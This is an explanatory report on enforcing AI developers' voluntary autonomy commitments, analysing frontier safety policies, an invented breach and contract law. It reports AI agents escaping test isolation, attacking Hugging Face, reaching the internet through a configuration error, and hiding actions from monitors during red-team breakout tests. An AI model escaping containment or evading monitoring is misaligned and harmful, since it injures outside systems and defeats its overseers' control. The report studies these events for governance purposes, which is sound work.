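# Enforcing AI autonomy commitments that no party has legal standing to enforce

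## What is an AI autonomy commitment, and what would it take to enforce one?

An AI autonomy commitment is a condition that an AI developer sets for itself and must meet before one of its systems may act with wider permissions or less human supervision. Some of these conditions are in internal rules that outsiders never see. The public ones are mostly in frontier safety policies, documents that state which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes these policies as frameworks in which developers "pre-commit to safety measures" that apply once a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The nonprofit METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), listed twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

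Companies adopted most of these policies voluntarily. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that most industry risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. A company that breaks a promise to the public, unlike one that breaks a supply contract, may face no legal challenge, partly because of how such promises work.

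### Agents and autonomy

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Its working definition is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside software or sending messages to other agents. A chatbot that writes code for someone to copy is not an agent under this definition, but the same model becomes one when its developer gives it a terminal to run the code.

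An agent's autonomy is separate from its skill. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", and treats it as a design choice. The paper sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work throughout, while an observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. To show that the level is a choice, the paper describes how one imaginary agent, with the same model, tools and assignment, would behave at all five levels. A developer can therefore hold a very capable agent at low autonomy by making it consult its user before each action. A developer is also able to keep a promise about autonomy because it controls the approval settings, even though it cannot know in advance how capable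 its next model will be.

A developer can grant an agent more autonomy in several ways. One is to expand its permissions, meaning the actions it may take without asking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn that off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. A developer can also let an agent work longer unsupervised. The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

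Access to outside systems is the third. Feng and colleagues call this agency and distinguish it from autonomy, since an agent whose only tool is a calculator could run all day without supervision and still have no access to outside systems. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also distinguishes human approval, which the designer can choose to require, from reversibility, which depends on the action. A programmer can reverse an agent's edit to a local file, but nobody can reliably recall an email once a stranger has read it. The last is the use of agents in AI research itself. METR lists automated AI research and development among the three most common threat models in the published policies. The worry is that such systems would speed up the development of their own successors.

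AI autonomy has no common scale. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires an agent at level A2 to wait for human approval before any consequential action, while an agent at A3 carries out such actions by itself within set bounds. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines A3 as a level at which the agent works under human supervision and a person can interrupt it. A company's promise to keep its agents "at A3" would therefore mean different things under the two scales. To be useful, a commitment has to state which action it covers and how that action is supervised.

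### The if-then form

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out the pattern that many of these commitments follow. If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer must delay deployment or development until they are. In the essay's main example, a model can guide a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may deploy that model only if a determined person would reliably fail to extract such help, and may even store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it.

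A complete commitment of this kind has a trigger, a required safeguard, a decision-maker and a consequence. Published policies are often weakest on the decision-maker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The best policy scored 34% and the median was 18%, and the reviewers often could not tell who held the final decision or a veto. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. The policies specify consequences more often. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and for halting development in eight.

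The Carnegie essay suggests that early voluntary commitments can also include "escape clauses", which let a company stop complying if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building more capable models. The essay presents these clauses as a way to avoid penalising responsible companies, which is a reasonable concern. But a reader has to check for such a clause before concluding that a company broke its commitment.

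Autonomy commitments differ from the weapons example in their trigger, which is usually the company's own decision to loosen supervision. In the weapons example, the trigger is a fact about the model, which the developer has to discover by testing and might honestly miss. To loosen supervision, someone changes a setting on a particular day, so a breach is easier to identify, at least for people who can see the settings.

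### An invented commitment and its breach

The following hypothetical commitment provides a fixed set of facts for testing each legal remedy.

> "Our coding agents will not act on the open internet without human approval of each action until an outside evaluator confirms that our monitoring catches at least 95 of 100 planted unauthorised actions."

A planted unauthorised action is one that testers insert to check whether the monitoring detects it, such as an attempt to send a password file to an unknown server. The trigger is the company's wish to drop the approval rule. The required safeguard is monitoring that detects at least 95 of the 100 planted actions. An outside evaluator decides whether the monitoring meets that threshold. The consequence of missing it is that the approval rule stays.

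The company then lifts the rule when its monitoring catches 88 of 100, and tells nobody. This breaks the promise in two ways, because the score is too low and no evaluator has confirmed that the monitoring meets the standard. In the terms of *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, the company's agents have moved from A2 to A3.

The company might have a reasonable defence of the decision itself. Feng and colleagues warn that a user who approves action after action can start approving them without checking. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often, and concluded that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters. Perhaps a monitor that catches 88 of 100 is safer than an engineer who has stopped paying attention. That would be a good reason to revise the promise openly,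 but it doesn't change whether the company kept the promise it had published.

### Four things enforcement needs

Enforcing an AI autonomy commitment requires a binding duty, a person entitled to sue, proof of the breach and a remedy that changes conduct. Any one of these can be missing even when the other three are present.

A company has a binding duty to keep a commitment when the law obliges it to, for example through a contract or a statute. Publishing the commitment on a website does not necessarily create that duty. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text as reproduced in the document archive AGORA, calls them "voluntary commitments". Under the text, companies are to set risk thresholds and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep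 its risks below those thresholds, but there is no penalty for a company that goes ahead anyway.

To sue, a person needs both a cause of action and standing, which are easy to confuse. A cause of action is a legal rule that makes certain conduct grounds for a lawsuit. Standing is a person's entitlement to bring a particular claim before a court. If a statute required the invented company to keep its promise but let only the state's attorney general enforce it, the company would have a legal duty, but a user could not sue under that statute over a breach. Courts apply particular tests to each kind of plaintiff, and those tests explain much of why so few people can bring a case.

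Anyone with the test report can see that 88 is less than the promised 95. Without the report, an outsider can see coding agents at work on the internet but cannot tell whether a human approved each step. Internal checks may not help either. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on their published documents, and seven got zero for the involvement of internal audit, though actual practice may be better or worse.

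Even the number has a gap in it. The promise sets no limit on how often the company may repeat the test. Suppose the monitoring really catches 90% of unauthorised actions, and each planted action is an independent trial. The chance of catching at least 95 out of 100 in a single run is then about 6%. Over twelve runs, the chance of at least one pass is

$$1-(1-0.058)^{12}\approx 0.51.$$

A company willing to repeat the test could therefore have about an even chance of getting a passing certificate for monitoring that falls short of the standard, if the evaluator agreed to count the best run. The hypothetical company did nothing this elaborate. But a plaintiff who obtained only the certificate, without the record of earlier attempts, could miss the problem.

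The last requirement is a remedy that changes conduct. If a court only ordered the company to refund one user a month's subscription, the agents would continue to act without approval. An order to restore the approval rule until the monitoring passes would do what the promise intended, although it could not undo what the agents had already done online. A fine might also work if it exceeded what the company gained by dropping the rule early. Feng and colleagues instead propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates". Each certificate would cap the level at which an agent may operate and would lapse when the developer changed the agent's tools or environment. This would limit the agent's permission directly, but only if customers or regulators refused to deal with agents that lacked a certificate.

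### Vague promises, changeable promises and promises nobody can sue on

Weak commitments differ in ways that affect how to fix them, but people often call them all "unenforceable". Small changes to the invented case illustrate these differences.

Suppose the company had written that it would "maintain human approval as appropriate until monitoring is sufficiently effective". This wording is so vague that even if everyone in the country had the right to sue, they would still struggle to show a breach, because the company decides what is appropriate and what is sufficient. Stelling and colleagues found similar language in most of the policies they reviewed, often attached to major steps such as pausing development. They acknowledge that such language may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain.

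Or suppose the company keeps the original wording, publishes a new version on Monday that lowers the threshold to 85, and has the evaluator confirm the 88 before it lifts the rule on Tuesday. Because the company can amend the commitment freely, it has broken nothing unless some other law or contract bound it to the older text. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies unilateral revision as a feature of the laboratories' voluntary commitments, and finds no external mechanism to take over when a laboratory's internal safety governance fails. Some revisions are corrections, since a developer may learn that a test measured the wrong thing. Under the Seoul text, companies can make changes but are asked to publish their reasons. Stelling and colleagues explain that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell an honest correction from a weakening.

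In the case as first described, the commitment's wording is fairly exact and the company never amended it. If nobody can sue, the problem is whom the law allows to sue, and better drafting alone may not fix that. A legislature could also let any citizen sue over a broken safety policy, but this would achieve very little if the policies consisted of phrases like "we may consider".

### Who might object

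Stelling and colleagues say that regulators, investors, civil society groups and businesses that build on AI models would find it useful to know what the policies commit companies to. The hypothetical breach affects a somewhat wider group.

| Person | Connection with the promise or the breach | Likely complaint |
|---|---|---|
| User | Runs the coding agent, perhaps after reading the promise | The agent acted online for them with no human approval |
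| Business customer | Pays for the agent under a contract | It took on a risk that it did not know about |
| Employee | Works at the company and may have seen the score | The company is breaking its own rule in secret |
| Shareholder | Owns part of the company | The breach may cost the company money and trust |
| Evaluator | Has the job of confirming the result | The company went ahead without its confirmation |
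| Owner of a system that an agent breaks into | Has perhaps never dealt with the company | Damage, and the cost of repairing it |
| Advocacy group | Follows AI safety promises on the public's behalf | The public relied on a safeguard that was gone |
| Attorney general | Enforces state law for the public | The company may have misled people or broken a statute |

The employee and perhaps the evaluator know about the 88 but may have lost nothing because of it. The owner of the damaged system has the clearest loss but may never learn that the promise existed.

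## What have developers promised, and have they kept it?

Real commitments are longer and less precise than the invented one, which is a single sentence that depends on one score. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is 21 pages long, and in it the company admits that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since September 2023, including five times in 2026, so anyone checking whether the company kept its commitments must first find out which version was in effect at the time.

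### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The part of the policy closest to an autonomy commitment is its threshold for AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if it determines either that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or that there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automated research. For the second condition, the company must observe or expect twice the normal rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling.

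Progress compounds, so doubling its rate is a demanding test. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The combined gain is $3 \times 3 = 9$. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of $9^2 = 81$ rather than 18. Anthropic gives this example in a footnote and warns that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress.

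The July version also settled a difficult case. If a shortage of new computing power would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools restored it, Anthropic would not count this as a dramatic acceleration, because the overall pace had not risen. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but AI could then do a great deal of the company's research without crossing the threshold, which makes it a poor measure of how much work the company has handed to its agents.

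On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the amended prospectus, where the company says it relied on its expectations of future models and on how fast its work was progressing overall, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

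METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If they had, almost four months passed between the crossing and Anthropic's announcement. Such a delay doesn't require bad faith, because the duty begins only when the company concludes that the threshold has been crossed, and it can reach that conclusion late.

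### Plans, recommendations and promises that depend on rivals

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks every leading developer should do. For automated research, it says it will fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also says it will systematically assess its models' alignment, look for weaknesses in its own safeguards, and publish risk reports, which at least one outside expert must review. Someone with access to the company could check most of this, but none of it obliges Anthropic to stop development.

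Anthropic's most demanding rules for the internal use of AI are recommendations for the industry. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with full access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require internal controls on everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO". A developer should also show that training has not given its models dangerous goals, or that they are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic says it uses these recommendations to guide its planning but cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

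The invented company could have drafted its policy the same way, recommending that monitoring across the industry catch 95 of 100 planted actions but promising only to "maintain or improve" its own. It could then have lifted the approval rule when its monitoring caught 88, without breaking any promise.

An appendix contains three further commitments, which depend on what competitors do. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold.

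| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|
| It has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
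| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"We will delay" is as firm as any wording in Anthropic's policy, but neither promise to delay applies in a race where several companies are close to the threshold and one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic would then have no clear lead, and its competitors would not all be safe. Yet this is when an outsider might most want somebody to slow down. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that only describes an attitude and gives a court or a critic little basis for finding a breach.

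The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance. The board and the trust have to approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other developers' models already pose.

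For models that Anthropic uses only internally, the policy mostly requires disclosure. The company's periodic risk reports must cover at least any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company determines between reports that a model already in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model can keep running during that time.

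### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers AI self-improvement as well as cybersecurity and biological and chemical risks. The company writes that it "won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards" that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The promise is firmly worded, but "sufficiently" leaves much to judgement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes the framework's two levels: models with High capability need safeguards before deployment, and models with Critical capability also need them during development.

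That makes Critical the more important level for agents still inside the laboratory. Yet *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 text, found that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. It concluded that High capability in cybersecurity would "probably" also require safeguards against misaligned behaviour when the company used a model internally on a large scale. A breach of that rule would be hard to establish if a careful reader can conclude only that it "probably" applies.

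OpenAI put several of the behaviours most relevant to autonomy in separate "research categories". These include autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps itself running, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test. The Decoder describes them as areas the company did not yet understand well enough or could not yet test properly. It was reasonable to wait for better tests before setting thresholds, but until OpenAI set them, it had made few commitments about these behaviours that it could break.

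According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI had previously said that it would release nothing above "medium risk", but Fortune (2025) reported that the April revision of the framework left room for it to release a model at the Critical level if a rival had already released a similar one.

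A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes a model that evades its developer's controls. The framework states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". By that sentence alone, a company that skipped an assessment during development would not have broken its commitment.

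The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, sets two capability levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches one if it has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other if it can do all the work of a Google research team. At these levels the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. It has extended this review to cover large-scale internal use as well as public releases, which matters because an agent doing AI research may never reach a customer. A corporate governance body judges whether the argument is good enough, so here too the company sets the condition and decides whether it has met it.

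### What the scores measure

The invented company breaks its promise when it lifts the approval rule at a score of 88. If it openly lowered the threshold to 85 first, it would be amending the promise. If it repeated the test until a lucky run produced 95, it would be meeting the promise only technically. The three cases differ in law and in the evidence needed to show them, though outsiders may disapprove of all three. The available studies of compliance were not designed to distinguish them.

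Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came closest to measuring whether companies keep their promises. They used a detailed rubric for each of eight voluntary commitments, made to the White House from 2023 onwards, to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

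The study measured how far the public could confirm that companies had kept their commitments, and for weight security the public mostly could not. A company that scored zero might still guard its weights well but publish nothing, perhaps because details would help an attacker. A company can also describe a safeguard in public and then apply it badly. OpenAI's high score came a year before its agents attacked another company, so it is not evidence of whether OpenAI kept the promises at stake in that episode.

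Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve safety frameworks, and the best score was 34%. They graded the written policies, not the companies' conduct, so 34% is not the share of promises that the best company kept. A company could ignore a policy that scored 100%, or fully follow a thin one that scored 10%.

Developers' own accounts fill part of the gap. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) still displays a review from October 2024 of how well it had followed the first version of its policy. The company found four shortfalls:

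- It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks named in the policy for testing autonomy without first changing the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

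Anthropic judged that all four failures posed minimal risk. That seems fair for a three-day delay, but less clearly so for tests that may have understated a model's capabilities. The company deserves credit for reporting failures that outsiders could not have found. It then lengthened the evaluation interval from three months to six, saying the old deadline had led to rushed work. The public record doesn't settle whether this was a reasonable correction based on experience or a way to make the commitment easier to keep.

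In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, for some of its models. The same month, it amended the security standard for those protections so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question came mainly from large numbers of users, and that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. That may be true, but the amendment still made the standard easier to meet in the month Anthropic had to meet it.

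Anthropic has also kept some of its promises. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reports that it built an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards, and that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months before its deadline. It had set a fairly clear test in advance. The method had to match or exceed what outside participants found through the company's bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but it had published the target and the deadline beforehand, which is not true of most items in these policies.

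### How Anthropic removed its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's central promise was much simpler and did not depend on what any other company did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a public promise that Anthropic will not train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

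On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the reasons, beginning with the difficulty of telling when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended.

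Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but governments had moved slowly and political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards planned for future models also looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had described its own highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" and said that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but rejected this because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

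In the current version, Anthropic adds the argument that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". OpenAI has since made a similar argument. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports OpenAI's proposal that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, with common standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

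The argument is stronger against an indefinite pause than against a short one. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart.

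Anthropic paused after it had dropped its pledge to do so. It chose the date and length of the delay, and could have cancelled it the next day without breaking its published policy. That discretion will matter to people who don't trust the company's judgement, while those who do may think the old pledge was unnecessary.

Anthropic amended its policy openly in February, publishing the new text, giving its reasons and keeping the old versions available. The timing, however, raises doubts about its motive. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had stated that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's threshold for AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The company says it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels, which is better than doing so afterwards. But a company that expected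 to break a promise soon and preferred to change it first would say the same, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

Critics have focused on what Anthropic gave up. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list in which Nathan Calvin objects that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give adequate assurance about risk. He also says that the separate compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside the policy contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. This second complaint matters more for autonomy commitments, because a company's own research agents may do their riskiest work before any release.

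### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest failure of containment in 2026 was an accident at OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were in an internal test of their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from outside systems. METR later counted about 700 of them in the attack.

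Nolan (2026) reported on 25 July that some experts thought OpenAI's rogue models might belong in the company's most dangerous risk category (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines*). If they do, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development, and the models' escape would be strong evidence that those safeguards were inadequate.

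OpenAI could argue that, under the text, it decides which models are Critical. It first gave a model that designation on 1 September, seven weeks after the attack. The model was Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes as able, with the right tools, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, presented the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as separate developments. A strict reader could therefore conclude that the duty to protect a Critical model had not begun in July. Others would object that a duty to contain dangerous models is of little use if it starts only after one has escaped and the company has designated it Critical.

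The invented company knew that its monitoring had scored 88 and lifted the approval rule anyway, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay isolated and they got out. Whether an accident like this breaks a promise depends on what the company promised. A single escape breaks the promise "Our agents will not reach outside systems", but a company can keep the promise "We will take steps to isolate our agents" despite an escape. Safety policies tend to promise effort rather than results, which is understandable when no developer can be sure that its containment will hold.

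### OpenAI's pauses, and how they ended

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had responded by pausing frontier training and moving resources towards safety. This included a two-week stop to the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and restarted it on 28 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) added that the company was tightening isolation and network access across its research systems and preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

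The measures soon failed. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected training run and announced that it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

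OpenAI made this autonomy commitment outside any safety policy, and in one way it was stricter than the policies. It applied immediately to work inside the company, and the consequence was a complete stop. Its weakness was that OpenAI named no score or outside evaluator for deciding when to end the pause, so the condition depended only on OpenAI's own confidence.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of its work during the pause. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded in several ways. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and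 improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding their actions from its monitors.

On this evidence, OpenAI did what it had said it would. It added safeguards, tested them against determined attackers and then said it was confident. But the public learned of the restart only on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

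A promise to wait until the developer is confident gives outsiders little to check, though none of this proves that OpenAI restarted too early. If the invented company had promised to keep human approval "until we are confident in our monitoring", it could have lifted the rule at 88, perhaps in good faith, and truthfully said that it had kept its promise.

OpenAI has since become more specific. On 18 November it published safeguards covering research, internal deployment and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place without an internet connection, and that work halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI has also installed a mechanism that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This comes much closer to the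 invented commitment, because 40 seconds would plainly be too long, but the logs that would show such a delay belong to OpenAI.

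## Why can hardly anyone sue over a broken commitment?

Suppose the invented company's test report leaks and shows that the company lifted the approval rule at 88. Anyone who wanted to sue would have proof but would still need a cause of action. The main candidates in private law, which governs claims between people and companies, are breach of contract, promissory estoppel (a claim based on relying on a promise), and negligence in carrying out a task the company took on voluntarily. A plaintiff in a US federal court would also need standing.

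### Contract

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and consideration, which is something of value that each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. Courts sometimes find all three in a public announcement. In the English case *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the maker of an inhaled flu remedy advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who used the product as directed and still caught flu, and that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show it was serious. Louisa Carlill bought the product after seeing the advertisement, used it as directed, caught flu and won her £100. The Court of Appeal treated the advertisement as an offer to the whole world, which anyone could accept by doing what the company asked. Lawyers call this a unilateral contract, because one side makes a promise and the other performs an act.

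The invented company asks nothing of its readers in exchange for human approval, and it doesn't name a sum that it will owe them. A promise to pay every subscriber $100 if it lifted the rule early would put it closer to the smoke ball company's position. Users do pay for the coding agent, though, and could argue that the subscription also bought the safety promise. Passengers made a similar argument in 2004, after Northwest Airlines broke its privacy policy.

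After the attacks of September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave NASA the names, addresses, credit card numbers and itineraries of people who had flown between July and December of that year, for research on airline security. Northwest had said on its website that it gave hotels, car rental firms and other third parties only the information they needed for a booking. Passengers sued, and a federal court in Minnesota dismissed their claims. *The value of privacy policies*, a 2004 article on the news site LWN, quotes the judge's reasons for rejecting the contract claim. The judge held that the statement was not a unilateral contract because its wording let Northwest decide which information was "relevant" and who needed it. The passengers also hadn't alleged that they read the policy, and nobody can accept an offer without knowing about it.

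A federal court in North Dakota reached the same result in *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations* (2004). The judge wrote that "broad statements of company policy do not generally give rise to contract claims". He added that a plaintiff must show a loss as well as a contract and a breach, and that the passengers had alleged no facts showing one. The ruling carries less weight as authority because the passengers had not answered the airline's arguments on contract and were trying to drop that claim. The U.S. Department of Transportation also dismissed a privacy group's complaint about the same broken policy.

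The promise to catch 95 of 100 planted actions is more definite than Northwest's policy, because it leaves the company no discretion over the score or who confirms it. Most users who sued would still lose, because few would have read the promise before subscribing, and a user whose agent worked normally has lost nothing that a court could measure in money.

Companies can also avoid contract claims by stating that a published policy is not a contract. After a data breach at Delta Air Lines in 2017, a customer sued over the airline's published privacy policy. Manatt's *Court Holds Delta's Privacy Policy Isn't a Contract* reports that a federal court in California dismissed her case. The law firm FBT Gibbons called the decision the first in which a company defeated such a claim because its policy expressly disclaimed any contract. The judge also agreed that a federal airline law displaced the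 customer's claims, so the ruling is a less direct guide for AI companies.

Even a specific assurance may be unenforceable if the company has kept the right to change it. United Airlines gave "lifetime" benefits to customers who had flown a million miles with it, then cancelled some of them after a merger. In the Seventh Circuit's *George Lagen v. United Continental Holdings* (2014), the chief judge conceded that a lifetime benefit "that can vanish in an instant" sounds like an oxymoron. Lagen still lost, because he could not show a contract separate from the general frequent-flyer programme. The programme rules at issue in *Holli Hammarquist, et al v. United Continental Holdings, et al* let United change benefits at any time. AI developers revise their safety policies just as freely, and no outside body could object when Anthropic did so in May 2025, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential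 Opacity*.

A user with a good contract claim may have to take it to arbitration, a private hearing outside the courts, instead of to a judge. Customers sued OpenAI after a November 2025 cyberattack on Mixpanel, which collected data about users of OpenAI accounts. Alston & Bird reported that OpenAI cited its terms of use and asked that each customer arbitrate individually. A user of the invented company's agents would need to check for a similar clause before suing.

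### Promissory estoppel

Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce some promises even though nobody gave anything in return. The usual American test comes from section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. The company must have made a promise it should reasonably have expected people to act on. Someone must have acted, or held back from acting, because of it, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. The court may limit the remedy, for instance to the money the plaintiff lost by relying on the promise.

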